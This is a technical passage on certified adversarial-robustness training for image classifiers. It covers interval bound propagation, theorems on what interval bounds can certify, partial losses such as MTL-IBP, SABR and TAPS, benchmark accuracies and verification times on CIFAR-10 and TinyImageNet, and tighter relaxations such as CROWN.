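The wide CNN7 did very well across the whole range, but some of the best networks were smaller. With SABR, more than half of the best networks were standard CNN7s, mainly those with high certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's best networks included three standard CNN7s and one CNN5, and CROWN-IBP's also included a CNN5. With plain IBP, one standard CNN7 matched the trade-off of the wide ones. The paper lists no CNN9 among the best networks, which is consistent with the earlier finding that depth beyond seven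 layers is not worthwhile.

The researchers call this experiment preliminary. They limited verification to 300 seconds per image, which may favour small networks because large ones take longer to verify. Wide networks also take longer to train. Tuning MTL-IBP took 409 hours on the wide CNN7 and 237 hours on the standard one. Careful tuning improved accuracy more than width did in the earlier experiments. A tuned SABR network of standard width reached 81.96% standard accuracy and 64.11% certified accuracy, which are about 2 points and 0.8 points higher than the double-width network of Mao and colleagues.

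De Palma trained a deeper network, the 18-layer residual network PreActResNet18, with CC-IBP, which applies the loss to a weighted average of the adversarial logit differences and their IBP bounds. At 2/255, the network reached 73.40% standard accuracy, compared with an average of 79.83% for CNN7. CROWN certified 52.88% of the test images, but this figure is not comparable with the branch-and-bound results for CNN7, because De Palma's branch-and-bound verifier does not support the residual architecture. Most settings were the same as for CNN7, so further tuning might narrow the six-point gap in standard accuracy.

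Under adversarial training on TinyImageNet at 1/255, PreActResNet18 outperformed CNN7. It reached 50.90% standard accuracy and 39.98% accuracy under a PGD attack, compared with 47.18% and 36.07% for CNN7, although it trained for 30 epochs and CNN7 for 100. This comparison and the one under certified training use different datasets, but together they suggest that adversarial training can benefit from the larger architecture and that certified training, at least with these settings, cannot.

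Networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change don't need interval bounds for their certificates, and they can be much deeper. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales such networks up to billions of parameters. One of its smaller versions, with a depth of 32 and a width of 1,024, outperformed earlier networks with similar numbers of parameters. Further scaling improved accuracy on clean images but lowered certified accuracy, which the paper attributes to overfitting on small datasets. IBP-trained networks got worse beyond seven layers even on the training images, so overfitting cannot explain their decline.

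## Which functions interval bounds can certify

Experiments with width and depth test particular architectures and training methods. A more general question is whether any ReLU network, regardless of its size or how it was obtained, can compute a given function and also have tight interval bounds. Such a network exists for every continuous function if the bounds only need to be close, but for most functions, including the maximum of two numbers, none exists if the bounds must be exact. Researchers have cited both kinds of result as evidence about the accuracy gap.

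### Approximating any continuous function

A nonlinear function, like the linear ones discussed earlier, can have loose bounds in one network and exact bounds in another. For example, the network 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) computes the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, 1 − x for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and 0 for x ≥ 1. For inputs between 0 and 2, the two ReLUs range over [0, 2] and [0, 1], so IBP returns [−1, 2]. The network ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) computes the same function, and IBP returns its true range, [0, 1].

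In 2019, Baader and colleagues proved a universal approximation theorem that extends this to every continuous function f and every tolerance δ. Their proof cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. The slice from 0.3 to 0.4, for example, is 0 where f is below 0.3, equals 0.1 where f is above 0.4, and equals f − 0.3 in between. The slices add up to f. A separate small network approximates each slice, and a final clipping step keeps the network's output interval within the height of the slice.

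Suppose δ = 0.2 and f ranges from 0.32 to 0.58 over some box. Throughout the box, the slices up to 0.2 are at full height and the slices above 0.7 are at zero, and IBP computes both groups exactly. Only the five slices between 0.2 and 0.7 can add width, so the bounds are at worst [0.2, 0.7], which is within δ of the true range. Adding the intervals overcounts little because the slices rise together.

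Wang's extension of the theorem covers activation functions that level off on both sides, such as the sigmoid, and those that can be combined into such a function. For ReLU, the combination is ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. Multiplying its input by a large number makes it close to a step function, and Wang builds the approximating network from these near-steps.

Suppose a classifier is robust around every image in a finite set, and its output there stays at least a distance d from the decision threshold. By the theorem, some ReLU network approximates the classifier to within a tolerance below d. That network makes the same decisions around those images, and IBP can prove them all. Baader and colleagues point out that the original classifier can be a trained network. So there is a ReLU network that is as accurate as the PGD-trained CNN7 at 2/255 and that IBP can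 certify on essentially every test image where the CNN7 is truly robust.

That network may be enormous. The proof uses "bump" functions, each of which equals 1 on one box of a grid and drops to 0 just outside it. Wang's bump needs 4m + 2 ReLUs for m inputs, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with m. A grid that divides the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image into two parts has about 10⁹²⁵ boxes.

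Wang argues against an efficient general construction. Suppose a procedure could quickly convert any network with outputs between 0 and 1 into one with interval bounds accurate to within some δ below 1/2. A single interval pass would then approximate the original network's maximum output. But a logical formula can be encoded as a network whose maximum is above 1/2 + δ if the formula can be satisfied and at most 1/2 − δ if it cannot, so the procedure would solve an NP-hard problem. This worst-case result does not rule out small certifiable networks for classifying images.

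### Finite-precision arithmetic

These proofs assume exact real arithmetic, and rounding can break their constructions. The 2019 proof, for example, uses a four-ReLU network to compute the smaller of two numbers. In floating-point arithmetic, this network gives the wrong answer if one number is 1 and the other is so small that adding it to 1 still gives 1.

*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger theorem for floating-point networks. For any target function, even a discontinuous one, some network has interval bounds that exactly match the minimum and maximum of the rounded target over every box of inputs between −1 and 1. Exact bounds are possible because there are only finitely many inputs, with about 2.1 billion possible values per coordinate in the common 32-bit format. The theorem holds even when the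 activation function is the identity, because rounding errors make the network nonlinear, whereas in exact arithmetic it could compute only linear functions.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that there is no fundamental limit on what provably robust floating-point networks can express, but their theorem establishes this only for networks of unlimited size.

### Three points that no network fully certifies

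Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a result that seems to contradict the universal theorem. They consider three points on a line, where the network's output should be positive at 0 and negative at −2 and 2. Boxes of any radius below 1 around these points do not overlap, and the function 1 − |x| classifies the points robustly at every such radius. However, IBP cannot certify any single ReLU network on these points at every radius below 1.

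The proof is by contradiction. If such a network existed, its output would change sign at −1 and at 1, so by continuity it would be zero at both. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points on a line, the interval bounds for some interval strictly between them contain that output. Here, the bounds for some interval inside (−1, 1) contain zero, so IBP fails to certify the middle point at some radius below 1.

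A simple family of networks shows how this fits with the universal theorem:

f(x) = 1 − k·ReLU(x − s) − k·ReLU(−x − s), with k = 1/(1 − s).

Each network equals 1 between −s and s and falls to 0 at −1 and 1. IBP certifies the outer points at every radius below 1. Around the middle point, the box can include inputs that turn on one ReLU and inputs that turn on the other. IBP then subtracts both maxima, even though they occur at opposite ends of the box.

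| s | Slope k | IBP certifies the middle point at radii below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 |

For any radius below 1, some network in the family works, but no single network works for all such radii. The universal theorem guarantees a network for each given function and tolerance, whereas the impossibility theorem shows that every fixed network fails at some radius. As the radius approaches 1, the margin of a function such as 1 − |x| shrinks to zero, so no fixed tolerance is small enough for every radius.

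### One hidden layer

Mirman and colleagues also proved a limit for a single fixed radius. The points are again 2 apart, and their labels alternate between −1 and 1. For any radius a up to 1, IBP cannot certify any network with one hidden layer on 2/a + 5 or more such points (with 2/a rounded up). At a = 0.25, certification is therefore impossible for 13 or more points, although for any number of points there is a one-hidden-layer network that classifies them all robustly.

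A ReLU that opens to the right to create one turn in the function stays active at every later point. It widens the interval there even if other ReLUs cancel its effect on the function's value, so uncertainty builds up along the line. ReLUs that open to the left cause the same buildup toward the other end.

The theorem requires the output to be exactly 1 or −1 at each point. Without this requirement, the limit on the number of points can disappear. Suppose a = 0.25 and the output alternates in sign and triples in size from one point to the next, with a flat stretch around each point. If all the ReLUs open to the right, the IBP radius stays below two thirds of the output's size, so IBP certifies any number of points. This needs very large weights, because the output at the 13th point is more than 500,000 times as large as at the first.

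A second hidden layer removes the limit even for outputs of exactly 1 and −1. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, use a step that rises from 0 to β between x₀ and x₁:

β − ReLU(β − c·ReLU(x − x₀)), with c = β/(x₁ − x₀).

Beyond x₁ the outer ReLU is off, so the step outputs exactly β and adds no uncertainty to the bounds. A network can add or subtract one such step between each pair of neighbouring points, using one neuron per step in each hidden layer. Its bounds are then exact around every point. In this network, stably-off neurons remove uncertainty without reducing what the network can do.

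### Exact bounds for functions of one variable

Baader and colleagues (2023) studied which piecewise-linear functions a ReLU network can represent with exact bounds over every box. For functions of one variable under IBP, these are the monotone functions. A rising function is a constant plus a sum of steps, which are all smallest at the left end of an interval and largest at the right end, so adding their intervals gives exact bounds. A function that rises and then falls takes the same value on both sides of its peak, so the theorem of Mirman and colleagues rules out exact bounds.

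Tighter methods also handle convex functions, whose slope never decreases. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, the triangle relaxation allows any output that is at least 0, at least z and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). Take |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1]. IBP returns [0, 2] because its bounds allow both ReLUs to equal 1 at once. The triangle's upper bounds are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, so it returns the true range, [0, 1]. DeepPoly, mathematically the same as CROWN, keeps only one of the triangle's two lower bounds.

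| Method | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise-linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Yes | No | No |
| DeepPoly | Yes | Yes | Open in 2023 |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open in 2023 |
| Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The methods also differ in how many networks they can bound exactly. Simple one-layer networks can represent a convex function with 10 bends in 1,024 ways, since the ReLU at each bend can be active to the left or the right. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of these networks. If the function has a flat section, DeepPoly with the lower bound fixed at 0 is exact for only one of them. Baader and colleagues therefore hypothesize that training with a tighter relaxation would give the same architecture a larger effective hypothesis space, if researchers can overcome the optimization problems such relaxations cause.

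### The maximum of two numbers

With two variables, even the triangle relaxation fails to give exact bounds for a function as simple as the maximum of x and y, written as y + ReLU(x − y). When x and y both lie in [0, 1], the true range is [0, 1]. Since x − y lies in [−1, 1], its ReLU lies in [0, 1], and adding y gives IBP bounds of [0, 2]. The triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU above by (x − y + 1)/2, so its upper bound on the sum is (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1.

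Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of x and y has exact triangle bounds over every box. Any such network has finitely many linear pieces, so around some point on the line x = y there is a small region where its neurons switch on or off only along that line. Within this region, one can simplify the network to y + ReLU(x − y), up to scaling and shifting, without loosening its triangle bounds. The simplified network's bounds are inexact, so the original's are too. The result covers every method that bounds each ReLU separately, because the triangle is the tightest of these.

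Exact bounds are easy to obtain for a single chosen box. Clipping the output z at 1 with 1 − ReLU(1 − z) leaves the maximum unchanged on the unit square and reduces the IBP range from [0, 2] to [0, 1]. But on the smaller square [0, 0.5]², IBP gives the same network a range of [0, 1], twice as wide as the true range of [0, 0.5].

### Bounding several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations bound a group of neurons in a layer jointly, or one neuron together with several inputs. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, showed that these relaxations can bound the maximum function exactly. For inputs x and y between 0 and 1, bounding ReLU(x − y) together with x and y adds the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, so max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y cannot exceed 1. Nesting the function extends the result to any number of inputs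 in the same range.

No convex relaxation that works one layer at a time is exact for all networks. Mao and colleagues considered the strongest such relaxation, which keeps the convex hull of a layer's possible outputs (the smallest convex set containing them). In their example, a layer with two neurons can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1), which is in the hull. The next layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every output the layer can produce but 0 at (1, 1), so the relaxation gives a lower bound of at most 0. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

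Relaxations that span several layers have the same weakness unless they span the whole network. If a relaxation spans only a fixed fraction of the layers, adding enough layers that merely copy their inputs prevents it from connecting the two parts of the example.

Mao and colleagues also proved that, for any piecewise-linear function and any one input region, some network computing the function has exact multi-neuron bounds on that region. They contrast this with the impossibility results for single-neuron methods, but those results concern exact bounds on every box. Their network clips its output to the function's known range on the one region, and the same clipping makes IBP exact there too, as it does for the maximum on the unit square. Multi-neuron relaxations do have an advantage when bounds must be exact on every box, since they can bound the maximum, written as y + ReLU(x − y), this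 way.

### From theorems to trained networks

Inexact bounds can still certify an input if its margin is large enough. Suppose the true class's lead is 2.5 − max(x, y) on the unit square. Its minimum is 1.5, and the IBP lower bound is 0.5, which is positive, so IBP certifies the input. With 1.8 in place of 2.5, the IBP bound is −0.2 and the triangle bound is 0.3, so only the triangle relaxation certifies the input.

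The three-point theorem doesn't explain the accuracy gap, although Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation. The theorem requires certificates at every radius up to the point where the boxes touch, whereas CIFAR-10 benchmarks fix one radius in advance. At radius 8/255, the boxes around two images are separate if at least one colour value differs by more than 16 of its 255 steps, which is true of almost any two different photographs. If the boxes around images of different classes are all separate in a finite dataset, some continuous function classifies every box correctly with a positive margin. By the universal theorem, IBP can then certify some ReLU network on the whole dataset. The limit on what interval bounds can express therefore cannot explain why certified accuracy at this radius stays near 35%.

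The limits on IBP also do not apply to stronger verifiers. For the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, branch and bound certified most test images, while IBP certified almost none.

A theorem could explain the gap if it showed that networks of a given width and depth must lose accuracy to be certifiable. The one-hidden-layer result comes closest because it fixes the depth, but it assumes outputs of exactly 1 and −1, and adding one more layer removes the limit. Baader and colleagues noted in 2019 that if training doesn't find an accurate, certifiable network, either the architecture is too small or the optimizer has failed. The theorems don't rule out either explanation for CNN7.

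## Losses that apply interval bounds only in part

Branch and bound can finish proofs that IBP cannot, so several training methods use less of the interval bound in the loss. This constrains the weights less and leaves the rest of the proof to a verifier that runs after training. Each method combines an attack, which underestimates the worst-case loss, with interval bounds, which overestimate it. Methods can combine them in the loss, in the logits, in the input box, partway through the network, or in a separate penalty.

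### Averaging the two losses

The simplest method takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the IBP loss. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, call it MTL-IBP, after multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once:

(1 − α) × (loss at the attack point) + α × (IBP loss)

For each batch, training runs an attack, propagates the full box through the network with IBP, and takes a gradient step on the weighted sum. The radius ε still grows gradually at the start, but α stays fixed. Gowal and colleagues also used a weighted sum, but with the clean loss instead of the attack loss and with α rising to 1/2.

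The worked example shows how α changes the pressure on the weights. The network is y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the input is (1, 0), ε is 0.5, and the true class leads the only other class by y + 1.5. PGD moves x₂ to −0.5 and leaves x₁ alone, because x₁ does not affect y inside the box. There the lead is 0.5, which is the true minimum over the box, and the IBP lower bound is −0.5. With two classes the loss is ln(1 + exp(−lead)), which gives 0.474 for the attack and 0.974 for IBP.

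The last two columns of the table show how fast the loss changes under two small adjustments to the network, scaling up the output layer and lowering both hidden biases by the same amount. Training favours adjustments with a negative rate. De Palma and colleagues used the two middle values of α for CIFAR-10, 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

| α | Loss | Rate when the output layer grows | Rate when both hidden biases fall |
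|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (PGD) | 0.474 | −0.189 | 0 |
| 0.004 | 0.476 | −0.187 | −0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.724 | +0.061 | −0.311 |
| 1 (IBP) | 0.974 | +0.311 | −0.622 |

The pressure on the output weights changes from growth to shrinkage at α ≈ 0.38.

The biases matter more for capacity, because lowering them eventually switches neurons off. Both neurons are on at the attack point, so shifting both biases by the same small amount does not change y or the attack loss. All the pressure to lower the biases comes from the IBP term and is proportional to α. At α = 0.004 it is 250 times weaker than under pure IBP training.

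The IBP term can still matter when α is this small. In a network with very loose bounds, the IBP lower bound on the lead might be −100. The IBP loss is then 100, which adds 0.4 to the total loss.

### Mixing logits instead of losses

CC-IBP (CC for "convex combination") averages the leads before computing the loss. For each wrong class, it adds (1 − α) times the lead at the attack point to α times the IBP lower bound. In the worked example, the mixed lead is 0.5 − α, so α = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693, compared with 0.724 for MTL-IBP. De Palma and colleagues prove that the CC-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss at the same α if the underlying loss is convex, as cross-entropy is.

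The difference grows as the bounds loosen. Suppose the true class leads by 10 at the attack point, the IBP lower bound is −20 and α = 0.1. The mixed lead is 7, so the CC-IBP loss is about 0.001 and barely pushes the network to tighten the bound. The MTL-IBP loss is 2.0, nearly all of it from the IBP term. MTL-IBP therefore keeps tightening the bounds against rival classes that the true class already beats comfortably under attack, while CC-IBP mostly does not. This fits the values that De Palma and colleagues chose at 2/255, where α was 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.004 for MTL-IBP.

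Their third loss, Exp-IBP, multiplies the attack loss raised to the power 1 − α by the IBP loss raised to the power α. It also never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss. At 2/255 it needed a much larger α of 0.095, and its results were extremely sensitive to the exact value of α.

### Expressive losses

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses with a parameter α between 0 and 1 *expressive* if it meets three conditions:

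- The loss always lies between the attack loss and the IBP loss.
- It increases continuously with α.
- It equals the attack loss at α = 0 and the IBP loss at α = 1.

Expressivity here means the range of trade-offs that a loss can reach, not the range of functions that a network can express. The hypothesis is that this range matters more than the loss's exact formula, and the CIFAR-10 results support it. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, CC-IBP reached 80.09% standard and 63.78% certified accuracy, MTL-IBP reached 80.11% and 63.24%, and Exp-IBP reached 80.61% and 61.65%. At 8/255, the three differed by at most 0.6 points on either measure.

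The definition does not strictly cover the networks trained at 2/255. De Palma and colleagues computed the IBP bounds for these networks at 2/255 but ran the attack at 4.2/255, to give the attack more influence. The attack point can then lie outside the box that IBP covers, so the attack loss is not guaranteed to be smaller than the IBP loss.

### A small box around the attack point

SABR applies the full IBP loss, but to a smaller box. It works in three steps:

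1. Run a PGD attack to find a point with a high loss.
2. Place a box of radius λε at that point, and shift it just far enough to fit inside the original box.
3. Propagate the small box with IBP and compute the loss from the resulting bounds.

In the worked example with λ = 0.4, the small box has radius 0.2. The attack point (1, −0.5) lies on the edge of the original box, so the centre of the small box moves to (1, −0.3) to keep it inside. The hidden sums range over [0.3, 1.1] and [0.9, 1.7], and the lower bound on the lead is 0.3 − 1.7 + 1.5 = 0.1. For any λ the bound is 0.5 − λ, which equals the attack's value at λ = 0 and the IBP value at λ = 1. SABR is thus an expressive loss, with λ acting as α, as De Palma and colleagues prove for networks in general.

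For this input, SABR and CC-IBP give the same loss when λ = α, because no neuron changes state inside the box. They differ in larger networks because CC-IBP always propagates the whole box and then scales down the effect of the bound, whereas SABR propagates a smaller box in which fewer neurons are unstable.

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR adds a step called ReLU shrinking, which multiplies the interval bounds by 0.8 before each ReLU. CNN7 has six ReLU layers, so without biases the factor would compound to 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26. The shrunken bounds are no longer valid even for the small box, but they further reduce the pressure on the weights.

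### An attack on the later layers

TAPS splits the network into two parts. IBP propagates the input box through the first part to get an interval for each neuron at the split. A PGD attack then searches this box of intermediate values for the point where the second part performs worst, with a separate attack for each class. IBP's error compounds with depth, so stopping it partway avoids much of it. The overestimate from the first part and the underestimate from the second also partly cancel.

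The attack cannot undo errors that arise before the split. If the split in the worked example comes right after the hidden layer, the attack searches the box [0, 2] × [0, 2] and finds y = −2 at the corner (0, 2). No permitted input produces these hidden values, but IBP also gives −2, so TAPS and IBP have the same loss. TAPS improves on IBP only when the second part contains further ReLU layers where IBP would lose precision.

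STAPS combines SABR and TAPS by propagating SABR's small box through the first part of the network and running an adversarial attack on the second. How strongly the loss constrains the network depends on the relative size λ of the box and on where the network is split, which can only be adjusted in steps of whole layers.

### A penalty on the verifier's relaxation

IBP-R is the method closest to adversarial training. Its main loss is the loss at an attack point found in a box larger than the one to be certified (for CIFAR-10, radius 4.2/255 when certifying 2/255). It adds a small penalty on the looseness of the relaxation used later in verification. The penalty grows with the area of each unstable neuron's triangle relaxation, −l·u/2, where l < 0 < u are the neuron's IBP bounds.

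Stable neurons, whether on or off, add nothing to the IBP-R penalty. In this respect IBP-R resembles the stability penalty of Xiao and colleagues, which also depends on the product of a neuron's lower and upper bounds.

In the worked example, neither neuron is unstable, so the IBP-R penalty is zero even though the IBP bounds are loose. Lowering both biases by 1 makes those bounds exact but also makes each neuron unstable, with a triangle of area 0.5. The IBP loss therefore pushes the biases down, while the IBP-R penalty would push them back up. The original network is also easy to verify, since CROWN proves a lead of at least 0.5 without branching.

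### Tightness and accuracy as the bound weakens

The parameter λ moves SABR continuously from PGD to IBP, so varying it changes the strength of the bound while the architecture stays the same. Mao and colleagues varied λ for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. As λ fell from 1, propagation tightness τ dropped sharply, and standard and certified accuracy both rose until λ reached 0.4, where τ fell below 0.5.

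Over that range, the more heavily constrained networks had tighter bounds and lower accuracy, but did not yield more proofs. This comparison is stronger evidence about regularization than a ranking of unrelated methods, because only λ varies. It still does not show that tightness itself lowers accuracy, because λ also changes the loss that training must fit.

The turning point probably depends on the verifier. Mao and colleagues gave the verifier 200 seconds per image in this experiment, and a longer limit might have made even looser networks worth training. They allowed 1,000 seconds for CTBench, where the best networks at small radii were much looser.

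Mao and colleagues also varied ε at three values of λ on a three-layer CIFAR-10 network, and τ followed the size of the propagated box, λε, far more closely than it followed ε. Training with SABR at λ = 0.25 and ε = 8/255 should therefore give about the same tightness as IBP at ε = 2/255, because both propagate a box of radius 2/255. τ also followed λε on MNIST, except at radii above 0.2. For the same λε, training at a smaller ε gave slightly tighter networks.

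In STAPS, moving more ReLU layers from the IBP part to the attacked part also lowered τ and raised both accuracies. The effect was smaller because STAPS with no ReLU layers in the attacked part is SABR, which is already much less constrained than IBP. These losses do not consistently keep more neurons active than IBP does.

De Palma and colleagues varied α in their losses on CIFAR-10 and evaluated the networks on 1,000 test images. As α rose, standard accuracy fell steadily. The share of images that IBP could certify mostly rose, but certified accuracy under branch and bound sometimes rose and then fell. At a radius of 2/255, the best trade-offs were near α = 0.01 for CC-IBP and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, they were near 0.5 for all three losses, so the larger radius needed a much larger share of the bound.

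De Palma and colleagues tested an assumption often made in earlier work, that the best training loss is the one closest to the true worst-case loss. They trained networks with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set and evaluated them on the rest. In place of the true worst-case loss, they used a close upper bound from running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each logit difference. At 2/255, the training losses of the best networks were on average above this upper bound, and hence also above the true worst-case loss. At 8/255, they were below the upper bound. The comparison used only 100 images, but it suggests that a useful training loss pushes the network towards provability by the right amount and need not estimate the worst case accurately.

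### Gains at small and large radii

The table shows the CTBench results of Mao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, which do not include CC-IBP, Exp-IBP or IBP-R.

| Method | Standard, 2/255 (%) | Certified, 2/255 (%) | Standard, 8/255 (%) | Certified, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 61.27 | 49.96 | 35.25 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
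| STAPS | 77.05 | 64.21 | 51.49 | 35.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |

At 2/255 every method improves on IBP by at least 5 points on both measures. At 8/255 the certified accuracies are all within 0.3 points of each other. The methods still gain some standard accuracy over IBP, up to 5.8 points for MTL-IBP, although joint tuning of all methods later reduced this advantage.

Much of the difference between the two radii comes from the verifier. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reports the certified accuracy of the MTL-IBP networks of De Palma and colleagues under CROWN, without branching. At 2/255, CROWN certifies 51.35% of the test images and branch and bound certifies 63.24%, a gain of almost 12 points. At 8/255, the figures are 34.64% and 35.44%, and IBP alone certifies 34.61%. Branching adds less than one point at this larger radius, so a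 loss that depends on it can gain little from it there.

Using much less of the bound does not solve the problem at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 27.55% for IBP-R at this radius, almost 8 points below MTL-IBP, and a standard accuracy of 52.74%, also slightly lower. Part of the gap may be due to different architectures, because the comparison takes each method's best published result on any network.

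The gains are large on harder datasets with small radii. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, Mao and colleagues obtained 35.97% standard and 27.73% certified accuracy with MTL-IBP, compared with 26.77% and 19.82% for IBP. De Palma and colleagues found that SABR, which had done much worse in earlier publications, performed nearly as well as their own losses on this dataset after careful tuning.

Weak baselines exaggerated some of the earlier gains. In published results on MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP left 8% more images uncertified than the best newer method. When Mao and colleagues tuned both in the same way, the difference shrank to 2.5%.

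The training procedure can matter as much as the loss. When an earlier paper trained a network in stages with the MTL-IBP loss (α = 0.5) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP could certify only 26.22% of the test images. De Palma and colleagues reached 34.61% with the same α. They credit the initialization and warmup penalties of Shi and colleagues and the switch from staged to ordinary training.

### Losing the guarantee in the loss

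In pure IBP training, a loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for an image proves that the true class scores higher than every wrong class throughout the box. Partial losses do not give this guarantee. The attack loss in the worked example is 0.474, which is below ln 2, but the network could still misclassify points in the box that the attack did not visit.

A partial loss can also be lower than the true worst-case loss. If the attack in the worked example had failed and returned the clean input, where the lead is 1.5, the MTL-IBP loss at α = 0.004 would be about 0.20, while the true worst-case loss is 0.47. In practice, the attacks seem to be reliable enough. Mao and colleagues point out that the small number of unstable neurons makes the loss smoother and the worst points easier to find. De Palma and colleagues used a single-step attack in most settings.

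All proofs must therefore come from the verifier. De Palma and colleagues first try IBP and CROWN, which settle the easy images quickly. For the others, they tighten the bounds of the unstable neurons and then run branch and bound for up to 1,800 seconds per image. An image counts as uncertified if the time runs out, so certified accuracy depends partly on the time limit and the hardware. In CTBench, 3.3% of test images withstood every attack on the MTL-IBP network at 2/255 but were not certified, compared with 0.1% for the IBP network.

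*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* measured how long a branch-and-bound verifier took on tuned CNN7 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Method | Average seconds per image, 2/255 | Average seconds per image, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 7.4 | 13.7 |
| CROWN-IBP | 27.1 | 9.1 |
| SABR | 52.0 | 15.5 |
| MTL-IBP | 47.4 | 11.7 |

Verifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 takes about 21 hours for an IBP network and about 132 hours for an MTL-IBP network. At 8/255 the methods take similar amounts of time, which fits the small contribution of branch and bound at that radius. Each figure is an average over several networks with different settings, so small differences between methods mean little.

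Cutting the time limit to 100 seconds reduced the total verification time for all the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours. These networks still had the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy, although the verifier certified somewhat fewer images. The paper recommends shorter limits for comparing methods and long ones only for final results.

The time verification takes can also limit which networks researchers try. On a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels, De Palma and colleagues ran branch and bound only for networks with α of at least 0.05. Exp-IBP gave the best result, with 22.73% standard and 13.30% certified accuracy at 1/255, compared with 15.96% and 6.13% in earlier work with IBP. De Palma and colleagues suspect that a smaller α would have given better trade-offs, but those networks would have taken longer to verify.

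## Tighter relaxations and robust teachers

Partial losses limit the damage from a loose bound by relying on it less. Training could instead use a tighter bound, which should need less distortion of the weights because it accounts for much of the cancellation that IBP ignores. It could also keep the interval bound and train the certified network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher. Both approaches improve accuracy at small radii, but at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 neither gains much over the best partial losses.

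### Linear relaxations

A linear relaxation such as CROWN bounds a network's output by starting from the last layer's formula and replacing each neuron with its upper or lower linear bound, depending on the sign of its weight. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. Terms that share an input can cancel along the way, which makes the bounds exact in the worked example.

For an unstable neuron whose weighted sum z lies between l and u, the common methods share the triangle relaxation's upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l), and differ in the lower one. DeepZ, which is equivalent to the relaxation of Wong and colleagues, uses the parallel line through the origin. CROWN uses 0 if −l ≥ u and z otherwise, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1], the methods give:

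| Method | Bounds |
|---|---|
| IBP | [0, 4] |
| DeepZ | [−1, 3] |
| CROWN | [0, 3] |
| True range | [0, 2] |

DeepZ improves on IBP's upper bound but has a worse lower bound, so a method that is tighter overall need not be tighter everywhere.

CROWN needs l and u for every hidden neuron and runs a separate backward substitution to get them, so its cost grows with the square of the depth. The CROWN-IBP method of Zhang and colleagues takes the hidden intervals from IBP and substitutes backwards only from the output, which makes the cost linear in depth. Its loss mixes two lower bounds on the true class's lead:

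(1 − β) × (IBP bound) + β × (CROWN-IBP bound)

Any such mixture is itself a valid lower bound, so the loss keeps its guarantee, unlike the partial losses.

CROWN-IBP certified 53.97% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, when the best IBP result was 44.12%. IBP training later caught up, as the CTBench results show. On TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP is still ahead of IBP in the results De Palma collected, with 22.14% against 19.82%.

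COLT, which Balunović and Vechev introduced in 2020, trains a network in stages. At each stage it freezes the earliest layers, encloses their possible outputs in a linear relaxation, runs an attack inside the enclosure, and trains the remaining layers on the points found. TAPS later used a similar idea with interval bounds.

### The paradox of certified training

Training directly on tight bounds usually works worse than training on IBP. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) measured this for five bounding methods in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They first scored each method on one ordinary MNIST network, using the area under the curve of the certified share of images against the radius. Unlike τ, which describes a network, this score describes the bounding method. They then trained new networks on each bound and certified them with the same bound at ε = 0.3.

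| Training bound | Tightness score | Certified, fully connected (%) | Certified, convolutional (%) | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 74.0 | 86.8 | Yes | Yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0 | 83.7 | No | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 70.5 | 75.4 | No | No |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 64.2 | 69.8 | Yes | No |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3 | 70.2 | No | No |

Here, CROWN-IBP means the pure bound, with β fixed at 1. The pattern also held on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and on CIFAR-10. The one exception was a fully connected network for Fashion-MNIST, where pure CROWN-IBP was 0.7 points ahead of IBP.

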